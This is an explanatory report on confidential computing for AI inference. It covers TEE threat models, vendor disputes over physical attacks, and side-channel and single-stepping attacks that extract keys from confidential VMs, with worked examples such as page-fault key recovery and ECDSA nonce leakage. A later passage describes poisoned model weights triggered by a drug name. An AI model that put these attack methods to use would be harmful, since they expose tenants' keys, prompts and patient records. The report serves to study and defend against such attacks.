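# Trusted execution environments and zero-trust multi-tenancy for AI workloads: known attacks and what protection remains

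## What a trusted execution environment does

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program, or a whole virtual machine, from all other software on the same computer, including the operating system. It is mainly used in cloud computing, where customers rent machines that they cannot inspect and that someone else administers. The industry calls this use confidential computing. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a reference paper from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines it as protecting data in use "by performing computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment".

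According to the same paper, a TEE gives some level of assurance that unauthorized parties cannot view or change the data inside it, or change the code that works on that data. Unauthorized parties can include the host operating system, system administrators, the service provider, the owner of the hardware and anyone else with physical access to it. Keeping the code secret is optional. The ability to prove to a remote party what is running is also optional, which is a little odd given the definition.

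AI companies are interested in TEEs because they do not want cloud providers to read their prompts and model weights. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues list several examples in *TDXRay*: Google has put generative AI into TEEs, Meta uses them for AI processing in WhatsApp, Anthropic has developed trusted loaders for confidential inference, and OpenAI has proposed trusted hardware for advanced AI.

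### The hospital, the model company and the cloud

This report uses one example throughout, in which a hospital sends patient records to a private language model. A company owns the model and runs it on a server rented from a cloud operator. Graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the arithmetic. The operator also rents capacity on the same infrastructure to other customers, its tenants.

The hospital fears that the operator's staff, or an intruder with their privileges, will read the records. It also has reason to worry that the model company could keep copies or secretly run a different program from the one it promised. The company fears theft of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them has the product. The operator worries that a customer's software will attack the host or prevent the operator from reclaiming the machine. The other tenants want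 their data protected from all of these threats, and the hospital and the company see each of those tenants as a possible attacker.

Ordinary encryption can protect the hospital's records on their way to the server and the data on the company's disks. But a conventional processor cannot multiply numbers it cannot read, so the server has to decrypt the records and the weights into memory before the model can use them. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* describes how a bug in the operator's software, a malicious insider or a stray crash dump can then expose them, often without leaving a trace. *Confidential computing*, a note from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), also places the risk at this stage, and adds that organisations lose direct control of their data when they move processing out of their own data centres.

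A cloud server runs many virtual machines, each with its own operating system, and a hypervisor creates and schedules them. In the traditional design, more privileged software can read everything that less privileged software holds, so the hypervisor can read every tenant's memory. Software protections help little, because whoever controls the layer below can bypass them. TEEs therefore put the protection in the processor. Homomorphic encryption instead allows arithmetic on data without decrypting it, but the Confidential Computing Consortium rates its speed as low and notes that a typical scheme cannot show that the server performed the right computation.

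### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which appeared in 2015, protect an enclave, which is a part of a program with its own code and data inside an otherwise untrusted process. The developer has to decide which part of the application is sensitive and separate it from the rest. Enclave pages are kept in a reserved, encrypted region of memory that neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can read or write. *MemTrust* (2026), a design for protecting the stored memory of AI systems, gives the size of that region as 128 to 512 megabytes. This range fits the original SGX design and is far too small for a large language model.

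Server customers mostly wanted to move existing software without rewriting it. A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) makes this possible by putting the whole virtual machine, including its operating system, inside the protected boundary. The company in the example could move its model server this way with few or no changes to the application. The two main designs are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX).

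AMD developed its protections in stages. Its first version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), encrypted memory. The next, SEV-ES, also encrypted the processor registers whenever control passed from the virtual machine to the hypervisor. Both assumed that the hypervisor was "benign but vulnerable" (AMD, 2020). SEV-SNP, which AMD has shipped in its server processors since 2021, instead treats the hypervisor as malicious and possibly working with other tenants and with devices plugged into the machine.

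Another component must take over the sensitive part of the hypervisor's old job, such as setting up keys and recording what went into each virtual machine (VM). AMD uses the Platform Security Processor (PSP), which its newer documents call the AMD Secure Processor. It is a separate microcontroller on the same chip as the main processor and runs firmware signed by AMD. Intel instead runs signed software, the TDX module, on the main processor in a mode that ordinary software cannot enter. The hypervisor calls the module to create, run or delete a confidential VM, and the module checks each request before carrying it out.

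The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. For SEV-SNP, it consists of AMD's chip, the PSP and its firmware, and the virtual machine itself. For TDX, *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) lists Intel's processor, the TDX module, the loaders that install it, the SGX enclaves that help with attestation, and the tenant's own software. Intel publishes the module's source code, but tenants must still trust that the signed module was built from that code.

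The hospital has to trust the model company as well as the hardware manufacturer, because the model company wrote the software in the virtual machine and the hardware treats that software as fully trusted. *Confidential Computing*, by Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues, says that the manufacturer becomes the only point of trust, which is fair for a customer who wrote the software.

### Memory encryption

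Data inside the processor package is in clear text because the processor has to compute on it. An engine in each memory controller encrypts data on its way out to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, using the AES cipher with a different random key for each confidential VM. No software, including the hypervisor, can read the keys. A thief who removes the memory modules to analyse them elsewhere gets ciphertext.

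The hardware must pick the right key for each memory access. In TDX, the upper bits of the physical memory address carry a key identifier. The memory controller uses it to look up the key in an internal table, then encrypts a 64-byte block, the size of one line in the processor's cache. According to Intel's TDX module specification (2025), the hypervisor assigns the identifier to a new virtual machine but cannot access the corresponding key. In SEV-SNP, the guest (the software inside the virtual machine) uses one bit in its page tables to mark each page of memory as private or shared, and the hardware encrypts private pages with that machine's key. Both designs need shared pages because the virtual machine has to exchange network and disk traffic with systems that do not have its key. Neither design protects the data in those pages, so the guest must encrypt it in software.

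The slowdown is modest. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud* reports that SEV-SNP slows a standard processor benchmark by about 4% and server-side Java by 2%, mostly because of encryption and ownership checks.

### Access control against the hypervisor

Encryption stops the hypervisor from reading the patient records, but not from tampering with them. The hypervisor could overwrite a page with garbage. It could save the ciphertext and restore it later, so that the guest decrypts stale data without noticing. It could also change the address translation so that two of the guest's pages map to the same physical page, or so that a guest page maps to a different physical page than before. SEV-SNP addresses all of these attacks with one rule. When a virtual machine reads a private page, it must get either the value it last wrote there or an error.

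To enforce the rule, AMD added the reverse map table (RMP), which records whether each page of memory belongs to the hypervisor, a particular virtual machine or the PSP. Each 4-kilobyte page has a 16-byte entry, so the table takes up about 4 gigabytes per terabyte of memory. For a guest's page, the entry also holds the guest address at which the page should appear. The processor checks the entry after translating an address, and any attempt by the hypervisor to write to a guest's page fails. Software cannot edit the table directly, so the hypervisor must use a special instruction to assign a page to a guest, and the guest must validate the page with another instruction before using it.

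The validation step catches switched pages. Suppose the guest has validated its address A, which maps to physical page X. A malicious hypervisor assigns a second page, Y, to the same address and changes its own translation tables so that A maps to Y. Y's RMP entry starts out unvalidated, so the guest's next access to A raises an exception. Because the guest has already validated A, it can conclude that it is under attack. This works only if the guest never validates the same address twice, which AMD leaves to the guest's operating system to ensure.

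Reads by the hypervisor skip the RMP check because AMD reasoned that the hypervisor would get only ciphertext. The attacks on repeating ciphertext, described later, exploit this read access.

TDX provides similar protection through secure page tables. A hypervisor normally maintains the tables that translate a guest's addresses into physical ones. Under TDX, each confidential VM has two sets of these tables. The hypervisor manages the set for shared memory, but only the TDX module can edit the set for private memory, which the processor encrypts with the VM's own key. One bit in the guest's address determines which set is used. The hypervisor still chooses which physical pages to provide, but the module keeps a record of every page and uses it to prevent the hypervisor from giving one page to two confidential VMs or placing it at two addresses.

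TDX also attaches an ownership bit to each 64-byte line of memory. If software outside the protected mode reads a line that belongs to a confidential VM, the memory controller returns a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext. An optional mode adds a 28-bit authentication code to each line, so a random alteration has about one chance in 268 million of going undetected. According to Intel's white paper on TDX, a failed check terminates the affected VM and leaves the others running.

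The operator still controls the machine under these protections. The hypervisor controls when a confidential VM runs and how much memory it gets, and can prevent it from running. It can also interrupt or terminate a guest at any time, which addresses the operator's own fear of losing control of the machine to a guest. The vendors' threat models and most of the attacks in later sections concern what else the hypervisor can learn or do from this position.

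### Measured launch and remote attestation

So far the hospital has only the operator's assurance that the protection is switched on. The first piece of evidence is a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into a TEE at launch. When the hypervisor starts an SEV-SNP virtual machine, the PSP hashes the initial pages together with their addresses, so a change to the contents or the layout changes the hash. The TDX module does the equivalent with SHA-384.

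The measurement covers only the starting image. This image arrives unencrypted, so it must contain no secrets, and under TDX it typically holds little more than the virtual machine's boot firmware. The operating system, the inference software and the weights load later. TDX provides further registers for hashes of what the guest loads, but the guest's own boot code has to record them.

Remote attestation sends this evidence to a distant party in a signed report. In the example, the model server generates a cryptographic key pair when it starts. It then sends the PSP a hash of its public key and requests a report. The report contains that hash, the launch measurement and the firmware versions, and the PSP signs it with a key derived from those versions and a secret in the chip. The company's key server checks the report and, if it passes, releases the key that decrypts the disk holding the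 weights. The hospital's software can make a similar check before it encrypts any records to the model server's public key.

In TDX, the module produces a report that only the same machine can verify. An SGX enclave called the quoting enclave then checks the report and signs a version for outsiders, so a TDX server still depends on SGX, Intel's older technology.

To be protected, the hospital must know what the measured software does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim of trusted computing as making sure that a correctly constructed program does what its instructions specify. A program that copies every patient record to the model company's storage can still pass attestation. The hospital therefore needs the source code, or an auditor who has read it, and a way to match that code to the hash. The later section on attestation covers what a verifier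 must check and how those checks have failed.

### Arm and Nvidia

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) also offers confidential VMs, which Arm calls realms. Trusted firmware, rather than the hypervisor, controls the protection table that tracks which pages belong to realms. Arm leaves much of the detail, including the choice of encryption algorithm, to chipmakers.

A protected CPU is not enough for the hospital's records, because the language model runs mostly on a GPU, and the basic designs of SEV-SNP and TDX treat every attached device as untrusted. GPU confidential computing, which Nvidia introduced with its H100 chip, extends the boundary of a confidential VM to include the GPU and encrypts the traffic between them. It requires a CPU with TDX, SEV-SNP or CCA. *MemTrust* reports an overhead of under 7% for language model inference.

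### Multi-tenancy and zero trust

Multi-tenancy means running several customers' workloads on shared machines, networks or accelerators. It is an economic arrangement, and the isolation between customers can be strong or almost nonexistent. A cloud operator that runs ordinary virtual machines without TEEs is still multi-tenant.

Zero trust is a design in which every caller must authenticate and obtain authorization for each access, regardless of network location. A caller inside the data centre must pass the same checks as one outside it.

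A TEE is a hardware boundary. Neither zero trust nor multi-tenancy implies one, although people often use the terms together. *MemTrust* presents its TEE-based design as a zero-trust architecture. In the hospital example, multi-tenancy is the reason strangers' software may run next to the hospital's records. A zero-trust policy determines whether a given hospital employee or program may query the model, but it doesn't stop an administrator from reading the server's memory directly. The TEE prevents that, but it also protects a session that someone opened with a stolen hospital password.

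## What the threat model covers and what it leaves out

A threat model sets out which attackers a system should withstand, what those attackers can do, and which components users have to trust. If researchers break a TEE using a method its threat model covers, the manufacturer treats the result as a vulnerability and tries to fix it, but customers have to deal with attacks outside the model themselves.

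### SEV-SNP and TDX

AMD's and Intel's confidential VM designs both treat the hypervisor, the host's boot firmware, attached devices and other tenants' virtual machines as hostile. Intel's white paper on TDX also includes the platform administrator. Both designs assume these attackers can run any software on the host. AMD's design also covers an operator who reinstalls an old, flawed version of the PSP's firmware, because the tenant can check the version cryptographically.

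The threat model does not cover denial of service (stopping a system from working) by the host against a guest. Intel acknowledges in its security specification for TDX guests that the hypervisor can do this by default. The operator in the example can cut off the hospital's queries, but learns nothing about a patient from that alone.

Side channels are a more serious omission. A side channel is an observable effect of a computation, such as its timing or memory accesses, that reveals secrets. Programs on one processor share caches and other internal parts, so one program can sometimes infer what another is doing. In its 2020 paper on SEV-SNP, AMD wrote that its hardware does not specifically prevent such attacks on processor structures, and that developers should write sensitive code, such as cryptographic libraries, to resist them. AMD also excluded fingerprinting, in which the host works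 out from access patterns which program a virtual machine is running. AMD argued that the data in a virtual machine is usually more sensitive than the identity of the software. That is reasonable for a database, but with a language model the access patterns can reveal the text itself.

For physical attacks, the important distinction is between memory at rest and memory in use. Both companies cover theft of memory modules, but AMD excludes attacks on the memory bus of a running machine. In 2020 it described these attacks as very complex and requiring "a significant level of local access and resources".

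Intel's position is less clear. Its white paper describes TDX as adding defence against limited forms of physical attack, including capturing, modifying and aliasing memory contents (aliasing makes two addresses refer to the same memory). The only physical attack it clearly excludes from this protection is replay, where the attacker puts back old data. A newer document on memory protection, from Intel (2026), describes weaker protection. It rates confidentiality against physical attackers as "partial", which a note defines as protection from someone who sees the ciphertext only once. That covers the theft of a memory module, but not a device on the bus of a running server, which can read the ciphertext repeatedly. Integrity protection is partial with the optional authentication codes and absent without them, and replay protection is absent either way.

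### Nvidia's GPUs

GPU confidential computing extends the CPU's threat model to the GPU and its connection to the host. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al.) describes an attacker who can record and alter traffic between the CPU and the GPU, replace the GPU's firmware, reassign the GPU to another confidential VM, or pull it out of its slot. The threat model excludes denial of service and attacks that open the chip package to probe the memory inside.

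Nvidia's white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), goes further than AMD or Intel on physical attacks. It puts "basic physical attacks" in scope and sets the goal of preventing interposers on the PCIe and DDR buses from leaking data or code. An interposer is a small circuit inserted into a connection, for example between a memory module and its socket, to watch or alter traffic. PCIe links the GPU to the CPU, and DDR is the server's main memory.

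Nvidia can deliver the PCIe half of this goal itself. The GPU encrypts traffic with a value that changes for every message, so identical messages look different and a replayed one fails its check. The same white paper leaves the DDR half, encrypting the virtual machine's memory, to the CPU manufacturers, whose threat models exclude attacks on the live memory bus. The company's weights and the hospital's prompts both pass through that memory on their way to the GPU, so their protection is limited by the CPU manufacturers' weaker guarantee.

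The white paper's coverage of side channels is also limited. It covers remote management controllers, debugging ports and performance counters, all of which Nvidia disables or restricts in confidential mode. Leaks through the GPU's own caches are on neither the in-scope nor the out-of-scope list.

Products built on these chips can have their own threat models. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI on CPUs and GPUs, assumes an attacker who can physically probe memory but excludes side channels. Its resistance to probing presumably depends on the underlying processors, so a buyer would need to check the processors' threat model as well as the product's.

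### How AMD and Intel respond to attacks

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published *TEE.fail*, an attack that uses an interposer to extract secrets from current Intel and AMD servers. In its bulletin, *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD acknowledged that the attack compromises encrypted data at runtime but said it had no plans to provide mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD responded the same way in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* to another attack that requires access to the motherboard. In an announcement also titled *TEE.fail* (2025), published the same day as AMD's bulletin, Intel said the research did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

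Intel (2025) had explained its reasoning a day earlier, in a note on two older interposer attacks. It did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because it had stated in 2021 that its memory encryption does not cover such attacks. A hospital security team that relies on the catalogue could easily miss the problem. Intel does recommend using the optional authentication codes against aliasing attacks, on processors that have them, and tells customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust.

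Intel and AMD gave similar answers on side channels. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz and colleagues showed that a malicious host can infer sensitive data from a confidential VM by watching the VM's memory accesses. Intel replied in April 2026 that software inside the TEE can mitigate the attack if developers follow Intel's guidance. In May, AMD told Hornetz and colleagues that all of the techniques were already known, documented and out of scope. It recommended constant-time algorithms, whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on the secret.

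This is normal advice for a cryptographic library, which is small and written by specialists. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) likewise argues that developers can mitigate most side channels in the application. But the software that serves a language model is much larger, and much of it looks up data based on the text it receives. The hospital cannot rewrite that software, so it has to ask the model company whether anyone has done so.

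Exclusions also affect what reviewers examine. Google left attacks that leak memory access patterns out of its review of TDX 1.5, although it acknowledged the risk. Even if that review had found no flaws, the hospital would not have learned whether it was exposed to the attack in *TDXRay*.

### Is it fair to exclude physical access?

Critics of excluding physical attacks from the threat model point to how vendors describe confidential computing. NVIDIA's product page, *Confidential AI Solutions*, promises to safeguard data "even from the host infrastructure provider". Kodalapura, writing for Intel, names malicious insiders among the adversaries that confidential computing has to withstand. The critics argue that the operator can enter the building and open any server in it, and that the equipment is now cheap. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* puts the cost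 of the *TEE.fail* device at $1,000. If all of this is right, the operator can reach data that it supposedly cannot. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, accepts that the attacks need physical access but argues that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

Defenders of trusted execution environments mostly dispute what the technology promised to protect against. *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from August 2026, says the customer distrusts the operator as the party running the hypervisor, but trusts it as the physical host not to attack the running hardware. On this reading, *TEE.fail* and similar results confirm that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. The primer adds that AMD has begun to narrow this exclusion.

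There is a practical case for trusting a cloud company with physical security but not with control of the hypervisor. An intruder who steals an administrator's password can attack thousands of hypervisors remotely, while a physical attacker has to get a person and a device to the right server. Data centres can make this difficult by restricting entry and vetting technicians, and outside auditors can check that they do. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) treats cloud companies as trustworthy on physical security because they also have a reputation to lose.

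An ordinary attestation report does not show where a machine is, so an attacker could run a genuine processor at home with an interposer attached. *Proof of Cloud* addresses this by having the cloud provider certify a security chip in each server. The customer then matches a signed statement from that chip to the TEE's attestation report. A match is evidence that the virtual machine is in the provider's data centre, assuming nobody tampered with the server before it arrived. The scheme also makes the provider part of the trusted computing base, which means that much of the critics' objection still holds.

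How much this matters depends on the site. At a very large ("hyperscale") cloud provider, a rogue technician would have to find the server that holds the hospital's virtual machine among many thousands, then fit a device without anyone noticing. The people who can find the machine in software may not be the people who can touch it. The defenders' argument is therefore strong for attacks by individual employees, but weaker for attacks by the company itself, which could order both groups to cooperate.

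Suppose the model company finds a cheaper GPU host with three racks in a rented room. The same person may have both the hypervisor password and the key to the rack, combining the two roles in the primer. There may be no guards or outside audit, and the firm may have little reputation to protect. SEV-SNP or TDX would still help against a remote intruder, but I see no good basis for telling the hospital that its records are safe from this operator.

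In a compelled search, by contrast, the operator may not want to cooperate. If a court orders it to copy the virtual machine's memory through the hypervisor, or police switch off the server and take the memory modules, investigators get only ciphertext. The threat model covers both cases. It doesn't cover an order to let investigators attach an interposer to the running server, and the risk to its reputation won't deter the operator from complying when the law gives it no choice. A position paper from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing is not enough on its own to meet the foreign-law requirements of the country's cloud security standard.

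The critics are right about the advertising. AMD and Intel offer protection only from the operator's software and from people who control it remotely. This is still worth having. Unmitigated Risk criticizes the technology but judges that it lowers the risk for most deployments, because an attacker with a compromised hypervisor now also needs a side channel, a physical device or a broken root key.

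### Coverage by asset and attacker

The table below applies these statements to the example, assuming that the model runs in a confidential VM with whole GPUs in confidential mode. The KV cache holds intermediate values that a language model stores for text it has already processed, to avoid recomputing them. It is as sensitive as the prompt it came from. A co-tenant is another customer on the same server, and an API user is anyone who can send the model queries.

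| Asset | Co-tenant | Remote intruder who controls the hypervisor | Insider with rack access | API user | Author of the code inside the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, except side channels | Yes, except side channels | In part: at risk while in CPU memory | No: answers can help train a copy | No, unless the author owns them anyway |
| Prompts and outputs | Yes, except side channels | Yes, except side channels | In part: at risk while in CPU memory | No: the server software has to keep users apart | No: the code handles them in clear text |
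| Training data | Yes, except side channels, if training runs in a TEE | Yes, except side channels, if training runs in a TEE | In part: at risk while in CPU memory | No: the model may repeat passages | No: the training code reads it |
| KV cache | Yes, except side channels | Yes, except side channels | In part: at risk if the server moves it to CPU memory | No: the server software has to keep users apart | No: the code creates and reads it |

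"In part" means that the manufacturers cover stolen memory modules and the link between CPU and GPU, but not attacks on the memory bus of a running machine or attacks that open the chip. Nvidia doesn't say whether it covers side channels on the GPU, so "except" is my interpretation there.

When a threat model covers an attack, the vendor has committed to defending against it, but the implementation can still have bugs. A joint review of TDX by Intel and Microsoft found three vulnerabilities that broke its core guarantee by letting an attacker either forge a guest's attestation data or take over the TDX module completely.

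### Risks inside the boundary

Almost all the entries in the last two columns are "no" because a TEE protects a program from its surroundings. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025) treats as out of scope for confidential computing in general any attack that exploits the application inside the TEE, and better hardware would not change this.

In model extraction, for example, a customer sends the model a large number of ordinary queries and trains another model to imitate the answers. The customer never touches the server's memory, and every query is authorized. The usual defences are to limit how much each customer can ask and to look for suspicious patterns. Looking for patterns is difficult in the hospital example, because the setup is meant to keep the model company's staff from reading the prompts. Any monitoring would have to run inside the TEE and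 report only what the hospital has agreed to.

Training data can leak in a similar way. Language models sometimes memorize passages and repeat them when given a similar enough prompt. If the company fine-tuned its model on the hospital's records and then offered that model to other customers, one of them might extract a patient's details. Training inside a TEE would not prevent this, because the details would be stored in the weights and could appear in the model's normal output. The company would have to remove identifying details before training, limit what the model can memorize, or offer that model only to the hospital.

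The code inside the boundary may also be malicious or badly written. A malicious program could copy the records, as the previous section described. A badly written one might write prompts to an unencrypted log or show one user's answer to another. Administrative tools can also expose data. *EnclaveX* assumes that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for running software on many servers, can use a standard command to open a session inside a confidential VM. Memory encryption doesn't protect data from that session, because the session runs inside the boundary, where data is in clear text. The model company has to disable or restrict the command.

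The guest must also treat input from the host as untrusted. Operating systems normally trust the hardware and hypervisor beneath them, so they may accept a malformed reply that lets the hypervisor take control of the guest from within. ANSSI says that customers must harden their workloads against attacks from the host, and that a complete deployment takes deep expertise. Operators can move an existing model server into a confidential VM with few changes, but its code will still have been written on the assumption that the host can be trusted.

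Poisoned weights are perhaps the hardest case. Suppose someone tampers with the training data so that the model gives dangerous advice whenever a record mentions a certain drug. The company publishes a hash of the finished weights, and the server loads exactly that file. The hospital's check passes because the hash only verifies that the file is the expected one, not how the model behaves. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about data from the web, noting that trusted hardware can show that a weather report came from a particular site but not that the report is correct. Attestation helps if an auditor has tested the weights, because the hospital can then confirm that it is using the same file, but an auditor who never tried that drug would have missed the problem.

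## Side channels and transient execution in processors

The hardware stops the operator's hypervisor from reading a confidential VM's memory, but the hypervisor and the VM still run on the same processor. Researchers have exploited this sharing with two kinds of attack that people often confuse. In a side-channel attack, the attacker deduces secret data from side effects of the computation (Schwarz, 2019, *Software-based Side-Channel Attacks and Defenses in Restricted Environments*). In a transient execution attack, the attacker recovers the data itself by making the processor briefly work with a value that it should have withheld.

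The distinction largely determines who can fix the problem. Most side channels leak a secret only if the program's behavior depends on that secret, so a careful programmer can close them. Transient execution can expose data even when the program handles it correctly, so the fix usually has to come from the manufacturer. In the hospital example, an obvious target for both is the private key that the model server uses to prove its identity. A thief with this key could pose as the server, and the hospital might then send its patient records to the thief's machine.

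### Page faults

The simplest of these side channels comes from memory management. Processors handle memory in pages, usually of 4 kilobytes. When a guest accesses a page that the hypervisor has marked unavailable, the processor stops the guest and reports a page fault, which identifies the page to the hypervisor. The hypervisor normally responds by supplying the page, but a malicious one can make pages unavailable on purpose and record the faults. Researchers call this a controlled channel because the attacker triggers the faults instead of waiting for them.

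Suppose a program processes the secret key 1011 one bit at a time. Its main loop, on page L, calls a function on page A for each 1 and a function on page B for each 0. The attacker has a copy of the program and knows this layout, but not the key.

1. The hypervisor makes A and B unavailable and lets the guest run the loop on L.
2. The first bit is 1, so the guest calls the function on A and faults. The hypervisor records "A", makes A available, makes L unavailable and resumes the guest.
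3. The function finishes and returns to L, which causes another fault. The hypervisor makes L available and A unavailable again.
4. The same thing happens for each remaining bit.

The hypervisor records the sequence A, L, B, L, A, L, A, L. Removing the Ls leaves A, B, A, A, which gives the key, 1011. The hypervisor has not read any of the guest's memory, and the program still produces the right answer, only more slowly.

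On SEV-SNP the hypervisor can do this by editing its own translation tables. On TDX only the TDX module can edit the tables for private memory, but the hypervisor can still request that the module block a page. *TDXdown* (Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth, 2024) therefore assumes that an attacker on TDX can use the page-fault channel. The channel can't distinguish the two functions if they are on the same page, so attackers combine it with finer-grained methods.

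### Cache attacks

A cache is a small, fast memory inside the processor that holds copies of recently used data in 64-byte lines. A 4-kilobyte page contains 64 such lines, so an attacker who can tell which line a program accessed learns far more than one who can tell only which page. A line's memory address determines which group of slots, called a set, can hold it. The slots within a set are called ways.

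In a Prime+Probe attack, the attacker fills a cache set with its own data, lets the victim run, then reads the data again and times the reads. If they are all fast, the victim probably did not use that set. A slow read means the victim loaded something into the set and pushed the attacker's data out. If the program in the example looked up different table entries for a 0 and a 1, and those entries belonged to different sets, the timing would reveal the bit. The attacker needs no access to the victim's memory, so encrypting that memory doesn't help.

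Memory encryption has created new versions of the attack. The cache can hold the same physical memory both as the guest's plaintext and as the ciphertext the hypervisor reads. To keep the two copies consistent, AMD's hardware removes one from the cache when software accesses the other. Giner, Neela and Gruss used this rule to build Cohere+Reload, an attack on SEV-SNP. Wilke and colleagues describe a similar rule in TDX, which lets an attacker remove a chosen line from the cache by accessing it with the wrong key.

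The hypervisor can also use performance counters, which tally hardware events. *Lost in the Pages* (2025) cites a finding by Gast and colleagues that SEV-SNP leaves as many as 228 of these counters visible to the hypervisor. Other researchers have exploited the controls that operators use to divide cache space and memory bandwidth fairly among tenants. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* places all of these techniques outside the company's threat model. AMD's *Prefetcher Side Channel Attack* concerns the circuit that predicts which data a program will need next. That attack requires several runs and works only on code whose branches or memory reads depend on a secret.

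AMD has made some attacks harder. The AMD SEV-SNP primer mentions separate branch prediction state and cache partitioning options, and says an SEV-SNP virtual machine is significantly harder to attack than an ordinary one.

### Single-stepping

The hypervisor's control over interrupts allows the most precise of these attacks. In single-stepping, the hypervisor uses a timer to interrupt the guest after each instruction.

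Single-stepping is difficult because an instruction can finish in less than a nanosecond, while the arrival time of a timer interrupt varies by far more than that. SGX-Step, a research tool for attacking enclaves, slows the next instruction by clearing a marker in the page tables that the processor must set again before the instruction can finish. The interrupt then reliably arrives during this instruction. *AEX-NStep* (Dutly, Groschupp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the attacker can also use the marker to tell whether the program advanced at all. In a dissertation, Wilke found that SEV-SNP is also vulnerable to single-stepping and released a tool for it.

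Suppose the programmer in the example moves both functions onto one page, so that page faults no longer distinguish them. The function for a 1 takes five instructions and the function for a 0 takes two. A hypervisor that interrupts the program after each instruction can count five interrupts or two and recover the bit. It still uses page faults to determine when to start and stop counting.

Stepping also makes cache attacks more precise. An ordinary cache attack measures the combined effect of many instructions, so the attacker has to repeat it and average the results. With stepping, the attacker can check the cache after each instruction, and *Obelix* (2025) notes that a single measurement can then be enough. *Lost in the Pages* combines stepping with the pattern of memory addresses to recover code in WebAssembly, a portable program format, from an SEV-SNP guest. A company therefore can't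 assume that a secret program stays secret in a confidential VM.

### The contest over single-stepping on TDX

Intel knew about these attacks from SGX and built a countermeasure into TDX. When an interrupt stops a guest, control goes to the TDX module before the hypervisor. The module checks whether the guest's position in the program has moved by more than twice the length of the longest possible instruction, which would mean that at least two instructions have run. It also checks whether at least 4,096 ticks of the processor's timestamp counter have passed. If neither is true, the module treats this as possible stepping. It blocks interrupts and runs a random number of further instructions, between 1 and 32, before returning control to the hypervisor.

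Wilke and colleagues defeated the time check by slowing the processor. The timestamp counter ticks at a constant rate, but the hypervisor can lower the speed of the guest's core. At a low enough speed, entering the guest, running one instruction and leaving again takes more than 4,096 ticks. The elapsed time then passes the module's check, and the hypervisor can single-step the guest without restriction.

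Their second attack, StumbleStepping, exploits the countermeasure. The module runs a random number of extra instructions by entering the guest once for each, and every entry leaves traces in the cache. A concurrent cache attack can count these entries to get the number of instructions. This is weaker than full stepping because the attacker cannot stop at a chosen instruction.

Wilke and colleagues used the two methods to extract private keys from OpenSSL and wolfSSL, two widely used cryptographic libraries. The target was ECDSA, a common algorithm for digital signatures. For each signature, the program picks a fresh secret number *k*, called a nonce, and computes

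*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r·d*) mod *n*,

where *d* is the private key, *h* is the hash of the message and *n* is a public constant. The signature consists of *r* and *s*, which anyone may see. Whoever learns *k* can therefore rearrange the equation and calculate the key:

*d* = *r*⁻¹(*s·k* − *h*) mod *n*.

An attacker who collects many signatures needs only part of the nonce *k* from each to recover the private key. When both libraries shortened the nonce to the right length, the steps they took differed slightly depending on its size. Earlier researchers had seen this difference in wolfSSL and judged it too small to exploit. ECDSA users choose among several curves, which are the mathematical settings for the signature. By counting instructions, Wilke and colleagues could learn roughly 15 bits of the nonce on one 160-bit curve and up to 7 on certain others. The attack was practical only for some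 curves, so it did not threaten every ECDSA key on a TDX server.

Both libraries corrected their code. wolfSSL published a CVE, but OpenSSL doesn't issue them for side channels within one physical machine.

Intel fixed the first attack described in *TDXDown* (2024) in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module. *TDXDown* reports that Intel acknowledged the attack defeated the purpose of its countermeasure, but rated its severity 2.5 out of 10 and said it posed very little risk in practice. Intel also said the flaws in the cryptographic libraries were independent of TDX, and it declined to fix StumbleStepping. The abstract of the Black Hat Europe talk *Improving Side-Channel Protections for Intel TDX* (2024) adds that internal researchers had separately found another way past the original countermeasure, and that the new version stopped both.

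In August 2025, less than a year after the improved countermeasure appeared, *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues) exploited a flaw in it. The researchers started their own confidential VM on the same machine and used it to work out the countermeasure's internal state. They could then predict and manipulate how the countermeasure acted on the victim. The attack's stepping accuracy was over 99.99%, higher than without any countermeasure.

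Each step took 3.7 milliseconds, so an attacker could step through about 270 instructions per second. At that speed a million instructions would take an hour, and a user would probably notice the delay. An attacker would instead use the page-fault channel to find the few thousand instructions that matter and step through only those. Rauscher and colleagues again recovered ECDSA secrets from OpenSSL.

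They also found that an instruction for removing lines from the cache bypasses Intel's defences. By timing it, an attacker can tell whether a chosen line of the guest's memory was in the cache. They used this to recover a complete AES key from 8,986 encryptions, though the AES version they attacked uses table lookups that depend on the key, and most current software uses the processor's AES instructions instead. With stepping added, one run was enough to leak the secret behind the one-time codes that people use to log in, which is more worrying for ordinary software.

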